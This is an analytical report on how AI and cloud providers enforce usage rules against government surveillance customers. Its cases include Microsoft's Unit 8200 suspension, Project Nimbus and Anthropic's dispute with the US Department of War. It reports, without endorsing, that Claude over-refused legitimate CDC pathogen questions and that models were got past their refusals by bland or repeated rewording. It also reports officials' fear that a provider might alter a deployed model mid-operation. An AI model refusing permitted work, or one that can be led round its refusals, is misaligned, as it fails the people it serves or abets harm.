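Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. Under the version it published in January 2026, Claude should treat a business customer rather like an employer and follow reasonable instructions even if the customer gives no reason. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give, and it should refuse some instructions whatever the explanation.

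Davidson and colleagues fear that AI will replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal can stop a coup. In the constitution, Anthropic also says it wants Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the people involved are using a fair process, can be held to account and are acting openly.

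These questions are easy to answer when a minister asks for a plan to cancel an election, but almost impossible when a clerk asks Claude to merge two lists of names, because Claude can't tell from the request what the lists are for.

Government customers may also use a different model. The constitution covers Claude models on general release, and Anthropic has some specialised models that do not fully fit it. Even when Claude refuses a request, Anthropic does not currently want it to report the customer to outsiders on its own initiative, so the official who made the request can try another way.

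On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, around five values. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value, but only within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. An authorised official's instruction therefore carries a lot of weight but is not decisive. The 2025 version listed persecution and mass surveillance among the harms that OpenAI's models should never facilitate.

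Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. Claude refused the Iranian security units' explicit requests for profiling but helped with their surveillance software. ChatGPT refused to attack a Chinese dissident but wrote covert propaganda for the same users. The models refused when the request itself made the harmful purpose obvious, and helped the same operations when the request was bland.

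Persistence can also get a user past a refusal, as when the user of the Malaysian platform negotiated milder wording. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and a user words it in ten different ways, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, assuming the attempts are independent. But the user would also be refused about eight times on average, a suspicious pattern that the provider could notice if it counts refusals. Refusals are therefore more useful when the provider can follow them up, even if each one delays the user by only a minute.

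### How the case against Israel's defence ministry emerged

Microsoft's dispute with Israel's defence ministry is the best-documented example of a large provider cutting off part of a government's service. It began with reporting by the Associated Press in February 2025. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), based on internal company data and interviews with Israeli officials, reported that in March 2024 the Israeli military was using Microsoft and OpenAI models almost 200 times as much as just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By July 2024, it was storing more than 13,600 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers.

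An Israeli intelligence officer told reporters that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe and translate phone calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance. The military could then cross-check this material with its own targeting systems. It said its analysts and senior officers independently examine the targets that AI helps identify. The military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, and OpenAI said the two had no partnership.

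In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. In the same statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

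On 6 August, the Guardian and two Israeli publications made a much more precise allegation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic spying agency, kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but with Azure it began storing the calls of millions of people. Its staff spoke of keeping "a million calls an hour".

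Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked in the recordings for an excuse.

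Microsoft told the reporters that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians and that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity. After publication, the Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft's findings soon made that denial hard to believe.

On 15 August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services on 25 September, before the investigation had finished.

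### An investigation without the customer's files

Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, so neither it nor Covington opened the ministry's files. According to Smith, they examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found evidence that the ministry used AI services and storage in the Netherlands. Billing records can show that a customer is storing an enormous amount of data, but not that the data consists of ordinary people's phone calls. For that, Microsoft relied partly on the Guardian, whose sources, Smith wrote, "had information we could not access".

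Microsoft's respect for privacy only partly explains why it found nothing in May. The first review could also have used business records, which should have shown the unusual storage in the Netherlands. The investigators knew much better where to look once a newspaper had named the unit, the country and the type of file.

Some employees may also have known more than they told their managers. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to hear exactly what Unit 8200 was storing, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* reports that several employees who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were still reservists. People familiar with Microsoft's investigation said it had examined conflicts between employees' duties to the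 company and their support for the army. An employee with an Israeli security clearance might break the law by telling head office what a project was for.

### What the ministry kept

The suspension covered specific subscriptions used by one unit. In 2026, Microsoft was still supplying the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including language translation, and helping to defend Israel against cyberattacks.

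The ministry might therefore have continued the same work on another account. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press story, reports that the military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not say how it would prevent the military from moving the surveillance to one of them. If Microsoft refuses to look at a customer's files, it can still watch for another surge in storage or translation, but a cautious customer could avoid a noticeable surge by spreading the work over many accounts.

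Hossam Nasr, an organiser with the employee group No Azure for Apartheid, called the suspension "significant and unprecedented" but far too narrow. Nasr is one of more than a dozen Microsoft employees who faced dismissal or arrest after protests against the company's work with Israel. In May 2025, an engineer interrupted a speech by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In August, protesters set up a camp at the company's headquarters and entered Smith's office.

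It is hard to tell how much the protests achieved. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, by the business and human rights think tank IHRB, credits outside journalism and the legal review rather than criticism by staff. But the journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and sources within the company, so some insiders did influence the decision by talking to reporters. Microsoft had also cited employees' concerns when it announced its first review in May.

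### The outcome of the review

Microsoft published its final account in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that Covington finished its work after the September announcement and that its factual findings did not change. The company promised improvements in five areas:

- stricter human rights checks before it signs national security contracts
- clearer rules for employees who hold security clearances outside the United States
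- periodic reviews of its policies and how they apply, for example when a war starts or a project changes
- better guidance for employees on what customers may do
- a channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously

The reporting channel addresses a weakness in how Microsoft learned of the problem, since an employee who recognised the recordings in 2022 could now report them without going to a newspaper. But the group that follows up reports and the managers who decide whether to act are all part of Microsoft. The protests and dismissals may also have made some employees reluctant to trust the channel, despite Microsoft's policy against retaliation.

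Microsoft's summary omits how many subscriptions the company disabled and which of the Guardian's allegations Covington could not support. In May 2026, EFF and four other groups had written to Microsoft asking it to release the findings and suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses. Soon afterwards, the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, and several other managers left the company. Ynet linked his departure to breaches of Microsoft's ethics code in dealings with Israeli security bodies, but the summary does not mention it. EFF complained that Microsoft had left outsiders to infer the connection.

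KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported in August that the organisers of the campaign against Microsoft still wanted the company to end all its work with the Israeli military.

### Whether the suspension did any damage

An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that other officials said Unit 8200 had expected the suspension and backed up its data. A Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre suggested that the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military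 responded to the Guardian's request for comment.

The delay between the article and the suspension was long enough for a very large transfer. The Guardian published on 6 August, and Microsoft acted 50 days later. To copy 11,500 terabytes in that time, the ministry would have needed an average speed of about 21 gigabits per second:

11,500 terabytes × 8 ÷ 50 days ≈ 21 gigabits per second

That is fast for an office, but a large cloud customer can easily do it. Microsoft had good reason to investigate first, because acting on a false accusation could have disrupted a country's defences during a war. But it announced the investigation publicly, so the ministry knew it might lose the service.

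Officials also had an incentive to play down the damage, to reassure the Israeli public and discourage other suppliers from suspending service. But *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, argued that blocking the storage of these calls was liable to harm national security, because the military listens to them for signs of planned attacks. The two claims cannot both be fully right. If the unit lost nothing, the suspension neither endangered Israelis nor protected Palestinians' privacy.

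A US criminal case provides some evidence that Israel did lose access to data. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 on the prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the 7 October 2023 attack. Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, had collected 50 recordings of calls on his phone lines and given the FBI copies of six. According to court filings cited in the article, a Shin Bet representative told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to open the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud service that held them. Al-Muhtadi asked the court to stop the authentication of the six copies. The article, from a small news site, did not report a ruling.

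If the filings are accurate, the backups were incomplete or the Shin Bet could not access them. Unit 8200 may have kept everything it needed for current operations. But the case shows that a suspension can affect people outside the dispute, here a court that needs to know whether a recording is genuine. A provider could reduce this problem by switching off translation and analysis immediately while preserving the stored files under seal. Prosecutors and defence lawyers could then ask a judge for individual recordings, but the customer could not search the rest.

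### Displacement

Displacement happens when a banned customer moves to another provider or to a model it runs itself. The planned move to Amazon would be an example of changing providers. A ban may achieve little once a system is finished. Anthropic's ban stopped Claude's engineering help with Lakana 360, but Mali's intelligence service was already running the platform on its own computers with other models.

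Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some actors had switched to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement became too much trouble, but he did not say how many. Anthropic can see when a banned user returns under a new name, but usually not when one moves elsewhere or gives up, so people outside the company cannot tell how common such switching is.

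A surveillance office can switch to another model fairly easily because its work seldom requires the best one. All the surveillance cases in Anthropic's September report involved the Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the more powerful Fable or Mythos. An agency that mainly wants translations and daily summaries can manage with a somewhat weaker model run on its own machines.

Even so, a ban can achieve something without ending an operation. Suppose a security agency uses a model to add 1,000 people a month to a watch list, and would otherwise do so for two years. A ban stops the work for two months, and the replacement model then adds only 900 people a month:

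- Without the ban: 24 × 1,000 = 24,000 people
- With the ban: 22 × 900 = 19,800 people

In an invented example, banning an agency spares 4,200 people, or 17.5% of the total. If the agency had prepared a backup and lost only one day, with no loss of quality, the ban would spare about 33. The result depends heavily on how prepared the customer is, so providers have a reason to keep an investigation quiet until they are ready to act.

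The calculation leaves out the possibility that a weaker model might make more mistakes rather than simply do less. An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting errors based on faulty machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. If a military loses a good translation service and replaces it with a poor one, it may attack the wrong people. A provider could reasonably say that it should not supply a better tool for unlawful targeting, but it cannot assume that a ban always reduces harm to bystanders.

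Delay and cost matter most while a customer is still building a system. Anthropic banned the account it linked to the surveillance company S2T while the company's platform was still a pilot. The developers could continue with another model, but they would have to test it and perhaps hire engineers, and a client might lose patience. In Mali, the consultant depended on Claude, so the ban may have made later repairs and improvements harder.

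Publicity can also help the people under surveillance. After Anthropic described Lakana 360, Malian journalists could learn that changing SIM cards would not hide them, because the platform can recognise their voices. Other providers could look for similar projects. A provider that bans a customer without telling anyone gives up these benefits and can no longer see what the customer does next.

The effect of a refusal by all the large cloud companies is less clear. Unit 8200 went to Microsoft because its own servers could not hold everyone's calls, which suggests that a joint refusal would have held the project back. But one source told +972 Magazine that using Microsoft's servers cost significantly more than buying the equipment would have. The unit could probably have built its own storage after some delay.

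Customers can also plan for a ban. Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that human rights laws in Europe might lead to orders restricting cloud services, but Unit 8200 went ahead. Berger expects that if companies cut off security agencies more often, governments will become more cautious about relying on companies, especially foreign ones. Providers would have no control over agencies that build their own systems. Journalists would also lose a source of information, because there would be no supplier whose employees could leak documents or whose records could be investigated.

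## Commercial pressure on enforcement

A provider that cuts off a customer for spying on people loses that customer's revenue, even if the customer replaces the service the next day. Protecting the people being spied on brings in no money, because they don't pay the provider. Whether a provider enforces its rules therefore depends partly on what it would lose by not enforcing them.

### The provider's calculation

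Suppose a provider's managers care only about money and have just discovered that a customer is misusing their model. They will enforce the rules when:

liability + reputation + staff departures + broken commitments > lost revenue + retaliation

The left side is the expected cost of doing nothing, which covers court judgments, sales lost to a scandal, resignations, and business lost because the provider ignored its own published policy. The right side is the cost of acting, which covers the loss of the customer's payments plus any retaliation by the customer and its allies.

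When a provider decides whether to enforce its rules against a customer, it weighs harm to the victims only if a court makes it pay for that harm, journalists make the harm embarrassing, or its managers care about it for moral reasons.

In an example with invented figures, a provider has revenue of $10 billion a year. If it ignores the misuse, it faces a 2% chance of a $200 million judgment, a 10% chance of losing $150 million in sales to a scandal, a 10% chance of resignations that cost $30 million, and a 5% chance of losing $60 million from clients who relied on its policy. The expected cost of doing nothing is 4 + 15 + 3 + 3 = $25 million. Acting costs a year of the customer's payments, plus 20% for retaliation.

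| Customer's share of revenue | Customer's payments | Cost of acting | Cost of doing nothing | Does the provider act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 million | $1.2 million | $25 million | Yes |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $12 million | $25 million | Yes |
| 1% | $100 million | $120 million | $25 million | No |
| 5% | $500 million | $600 million | $25 million | No |

The misuse is the same in every row, but the provider stops acting once the customer's share passes about 0.21%. The table stays the same even if the victims lose a total of $300 million. A law that gave the provider a 50% chance of paying for all of that harm would add $150 million to the expected cost of doing nothing. The provider would then cut off the 1% customer but still keep the 5% one. If managers gave the victims' losses a third of the weight they give the provider's own, that would add $100 million, just enough to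 change the decision on the 1% customer.

The example is too simple. Reporters take more interest in large customers, so doing nothing probably hurts the provider more when the customer is large. The provider can also choose a milder response than a ban, as Microsoft did with Israel's defence ministry.

Losing a customer may also cost less than the lost payments if computing power is scarce, because the provider can sell the freed capacity to another customer. Anthropic seems to have been in this position in the third quarter of 2026, when it used $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. If demand fell, losing a customer would cost Anthropic almost the full amount of the lost payments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company has committed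 at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases and owes much of that whether or not its customers use the capacity.

### How much one customer is worth

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its filings show that no customer supplied more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, but the five largest together supplied about 25%, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Sacra counts more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months. They spent $2.2 million on average, about 0.006% of Anthropic's revenue. A typical business customer therefore brings in too little money to protect it from enforcement, and commercial pressure should matter mainly for a few very large accounts.

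Small violators can together bring in substantial revenue. Anthropic estimated that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in those nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, about as much as one of the five largest customers. The company warned investors that stricter enforcement might slow its growth, but it did not predict that it would lose all of this business. The estimate does not measure harm, because a customer can break commercial terms without hurting anyone outside the company.

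Government agencies supply much less. Anthropic expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, according to court filings from March described in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. That would be about 1.5% of what the whole company went on to earn in nine months. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to US federal agencies for $1, presumably in the hope of larger contracts later. The largest public contracts are for general cloud computing, such as the Pentagon's 2022 agreement with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, worth up to $9 billion in total.

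A government can retaliate out of proportion to what it spends, so the 20% in the example is far too low for such a customer. After the US Department of War blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over use restrictions, the company's finance chief estimated that it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars of work for the department itself and "multiple billions" across the business. The Standard also reports that private customers became nervous. One financial technology firm halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 companies wrote to ask what their association with Anthropic might mean for them. Anthropic was asking a court for protection, so it had reason to make the damage sound large. Its revenue in the first nine months was still 13 times that of a year earlier, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

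AI developers are the hardest customers for cloud companies to lose. Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Amazon also invested $8 billion in Anthropic and by February valued that stake at $60.6 billion, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026). If Anthropic broke Amazon's acceptable use rules, Amazon would be enforcing them against a company that supplies it with Claude, owes it money and is one of its best investments.

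### The cost of leaving

Customers can leave an AI provider fairly easily. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based fees, and Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product.

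Grogan argues that governments will prefer open-weight models because a supplier cannot withdraw a model that the customer already holds. He also argues that such models have destroyed the advantage of companies like Anthropic, but Anthropic's growth since then makes this hard to believe. The first argument does not depend on the second, because an agency may accept a somewhat weaker model to be certain that nobody will switch it off.

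Low switching costs make a customer's threat to leave believable, so even a warning can lose the provider revenue. Anthropic has been moving large customers to non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Such a contract prevents a customer that resents an audit from walking away, but the provider may give up several years of guaranteed income if it terminates the contract.

### Project Nimbus

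In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its defence establishment. It was worth about $1.2 billion over an initial seven years. Officials worried that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might press the companies to withdraw. A lawyer at Israel's finance ministry told reporters that year that the tender rules did not allow the companies to shut off services in response to a boycott.

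In October 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported more of the terms, citing leaked documents and people familiar with the negotiations. Under the terms they described, Google and Amazon could not suspend or restrict the Israeli government's access, even if they found it had broken their terms of service. Israel could use any service that Israeli law permitted, as long as it did not infringe copyright or resell the technology. A company that cut off access would face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract.

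The reports also described a secret signal that would alert Israel if a foreign court ordered one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell anyone. The company would pay Israel a sum based on the foreign country's telephone code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39).

Amazon denied having any process to get around its confidentiality duties under binding legal orders. Google denied involvement in illegal activity but would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Israel's finance ministry said the claim that it made companies break the law was baseless, and it kept the terms confidential. Google had said for years that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to its acceptable use policy, and that the work is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services".

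Google's assurance and the reported terms could both be accurate, because a ministry can promise to follow a policy under a contract that bars the supplier from suspending service if the ministry breaks that promise. The policy would then be almost unenforceable. Microsoft also bid for Nimbus, and people familiar with the talks said its bid suffered because it refused some of the demands. In 2025, Microsoft was able to switch off some services for Unit 8200, which reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon.

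Nimbus was never a large share of either company's income. The whole contract averages $171 million a year. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google's cloud business took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so it now takes in $171 million in about half a day. Even in 2021, it took about three days. However, Google's cloud business was losing money then and badly wanted government customers, and a first national contract can help win others. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Google signed despite warnings from its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants that its services could be linked to human rights violations in the West Bank and damage its reputation.

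### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google had made its pledge under pressure from its own staff. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published AI principles that listed things it would not build, including weapons and surveillance tools that violate international norms. That October, it withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

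On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue. In the replacement, Google promises human oversight, due diligence, and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but does not rule out any product. In a blog post about the change, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that AI had become a general technology used by billions of people, and that countries were competing to lead it in a more complicated world. They said that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should build AI that "supports national security".

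They did not mention revenue. Five months later, Google was one of four companies to receive Pentagon AI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google's actions are consistent with wanting defence work, but also with its leaders having changed their minds about defence after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### Pressure to enforce

Employees won in 2018 and mostly lost in 2024, when Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Nimbus. Staff influence also depends on how easily a company can replace those who leave. Resignations do more harm to a company that competes for a few hundred specialists than to one with thousands of applicants for every job.

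Investors can push for looser or stricter enforcement. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicts "brutal quarterly earnings calls" if Anthropic's competitors outperform it. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) notes that venture capitalists used to avoid most start-ups with close ties to government because they considered politics and procurement too unpredictable. Such investors would want a provider to stay out of government work, or to avoid disputes with the government if it does take it on. Other shareholders want stricter checks. In 2022, a proposal for a report on how Amazon vets customers for its surveillance technology failed at the company's annual meeting but won about 40% of the votes.

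Founders often have enough votes to ignore both groups. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board. The company is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of "those materially affected by our conduct", a group that on paper includes the victims of misuse. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over that balance, so a Malian journalist under surveillance could not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps to look like a normal business. If so, the founders may be more willing to lose a customer than the filing suggests.

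There is little evidence that customers prefer a strict provider. Anthropic has advertised itself as trustworthy, but on the grounds that it keeps adverts out of Claude. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warns in its S-1 filing that its dispute with the Pentagon may lead buyers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. These buyers seem to want a supplier that stays out of trouble, and a provider can do that either by enforcing its rules early or by not enforcing them at all.

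Lawsuits most directly give a company a financial reason to prevent harm to third parties, if the injured party can afford to sue. In 2025, a US jury ordered NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells phone spyware to governments, to pay WhatsApp about $168 million for hacking its users. Nearly all of that sum was punitive damages, which a judge later cut to about $4 million, but the judge also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. WhatsApp is owned by Meta, one of the world's richest companies. The roughly 1,400 people whose phones NSO's software had targeted were not parties to the case.

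### How much of this was about money

Providers have sometimes acted against their immediate interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a serious loss given its total 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. The decision also helped Anthropic commercially by making it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude and by pleasing Washington. The rule was about ownership, so it shows that Anthropic was willing to lose money but not that it was willing to punish misuse. Anthropic's demand to keep customers' data for 30 days was closer to enforcement, and Mowshowitz lists it among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter.

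Companies have occasionally given a competitive reason for relaxing a rule. The essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety policy commitment that could have stopped it from releasing a model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also argued that a pause by one company would not make the world safer, so the reason was not purely commercial. The commitment applied to releasing models, not to how customers use them.

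Nimbus is the clearest evidence of a commercial motive. A seller has no obvious reason to give up its power to suspend a customer except to win the contract. If the reports are accurate, Google and Amazon gave up that power before any misuse had occurred. This inference depends on leaked terms that neither company has confirmed in full, but the finance ministry's public answer in 2021 supports the claim that the companies gave up the power.

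The evidence is much weaker for decisions about misuse that a provider has already found. Flock left its audit tool optional until a newspaper investigation, and Microsoft found nothing wrong until the Guardian told it where to look. Fear of losing customers would explain both, but so would respect for customers' privacy, poor internal communication or inattention. No published document shows executives at a large AI provider overruling their investigators to keep a customer.

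Such documents may come out in a lawsuit. Anthropic has already identified the customers behind the 5% to 7%, so it could also provide evidence now by publishing how long it took to act after discovering each violation, grouped by severity and customer spending. Outsiders could then see whether it gave its biggest customers more time.

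## Government pressure on enforcement: the US Department of War and Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on how the US military could use Claude. President Donald Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the Department of War designated it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products endanger national security. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other. In November, it was still waiting to hear whether the court that ruled against it would reconsider.

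### From contract to ultimatum

The Department of War and Anthropic agree on most of the facts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in August 2026 in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. In July 2025, it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

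The department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under looser rules than the public. By January 2026, the rules allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, so Anthropic's exception for governments had grown considerably since 2024. The department still could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets without a person deciding.

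Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either prohibition. It could not see the department's prompts or the risk score that monitoring software gave each one, and the software could not block anything.

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email from December to early March.

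Amodei gave a different reason for each prohibition. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

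On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic submitted media reports in court saying that the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software firm, about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Lin found nothing in the government's records showing whether the Anthropic executive had questioned the operation's legality, its morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to the use of its technology in the operation.

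On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI services contract. The argument then became public. Amodei published an essay calling for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply goods the country needs, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national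 security or as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War and other agencies had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period.

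A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred an aircraft manufacturer that sold to the air force from using Claude to write brochures for its civilian customers.

Agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, suspended access on its shared AI platform. The nuclear regulator prohibited Claude that Saturday. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

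Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The department's case

Hegseth mainly objected that a private company was limiting what an elected government could lawfully do. He wrote that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". A vague limit can also leave a commander unsure whether a lawful order breaks a contract. For example, if soldiers want to search the messages of 10,000 people after an attack, some of whom may be American, someone has to decide whether this is "mass surveillance".

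In a four-page memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the department would need to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, an officer might have had to call Anthropic during an attack.

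The department had some evidence that restrictions could stop Claude from working. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. A model trained to be careful about pathogens might well refuse questions from people whose job is to study them. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

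The government argued in court that ending the department's own contract would have left it with an indirect risk, because other suppliers might build Claude into what they sold to the military. Lin noted that Michael's memo did not mention this argument.

Anthropic's best answer was that it could not do what Michael feared. Once the department has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic must train a new one, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this, and Michael's second statement, a week after his first, discussed only the risk from new versions.

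That narrower worry is more reasonable, because Anthropic's training influences what each new model will refuse, testers cannot try every situation, and a military that wants the best models has to keep replacing them. But these points apply to every AI developer, and the government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The department therefore had good reasons to buy from someone else. Anthropic had offered to help it do so, and Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its supplier. A government-wide ban and an order to contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic were harder to justify.

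### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once. Congress wrote the older one, section 3252, after becoming concerned in 2010 that foreign components left military networks open to attack. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
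| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the department can do | Exclude the supplier from work on national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier and its use as a subcontractor on the agency's work |
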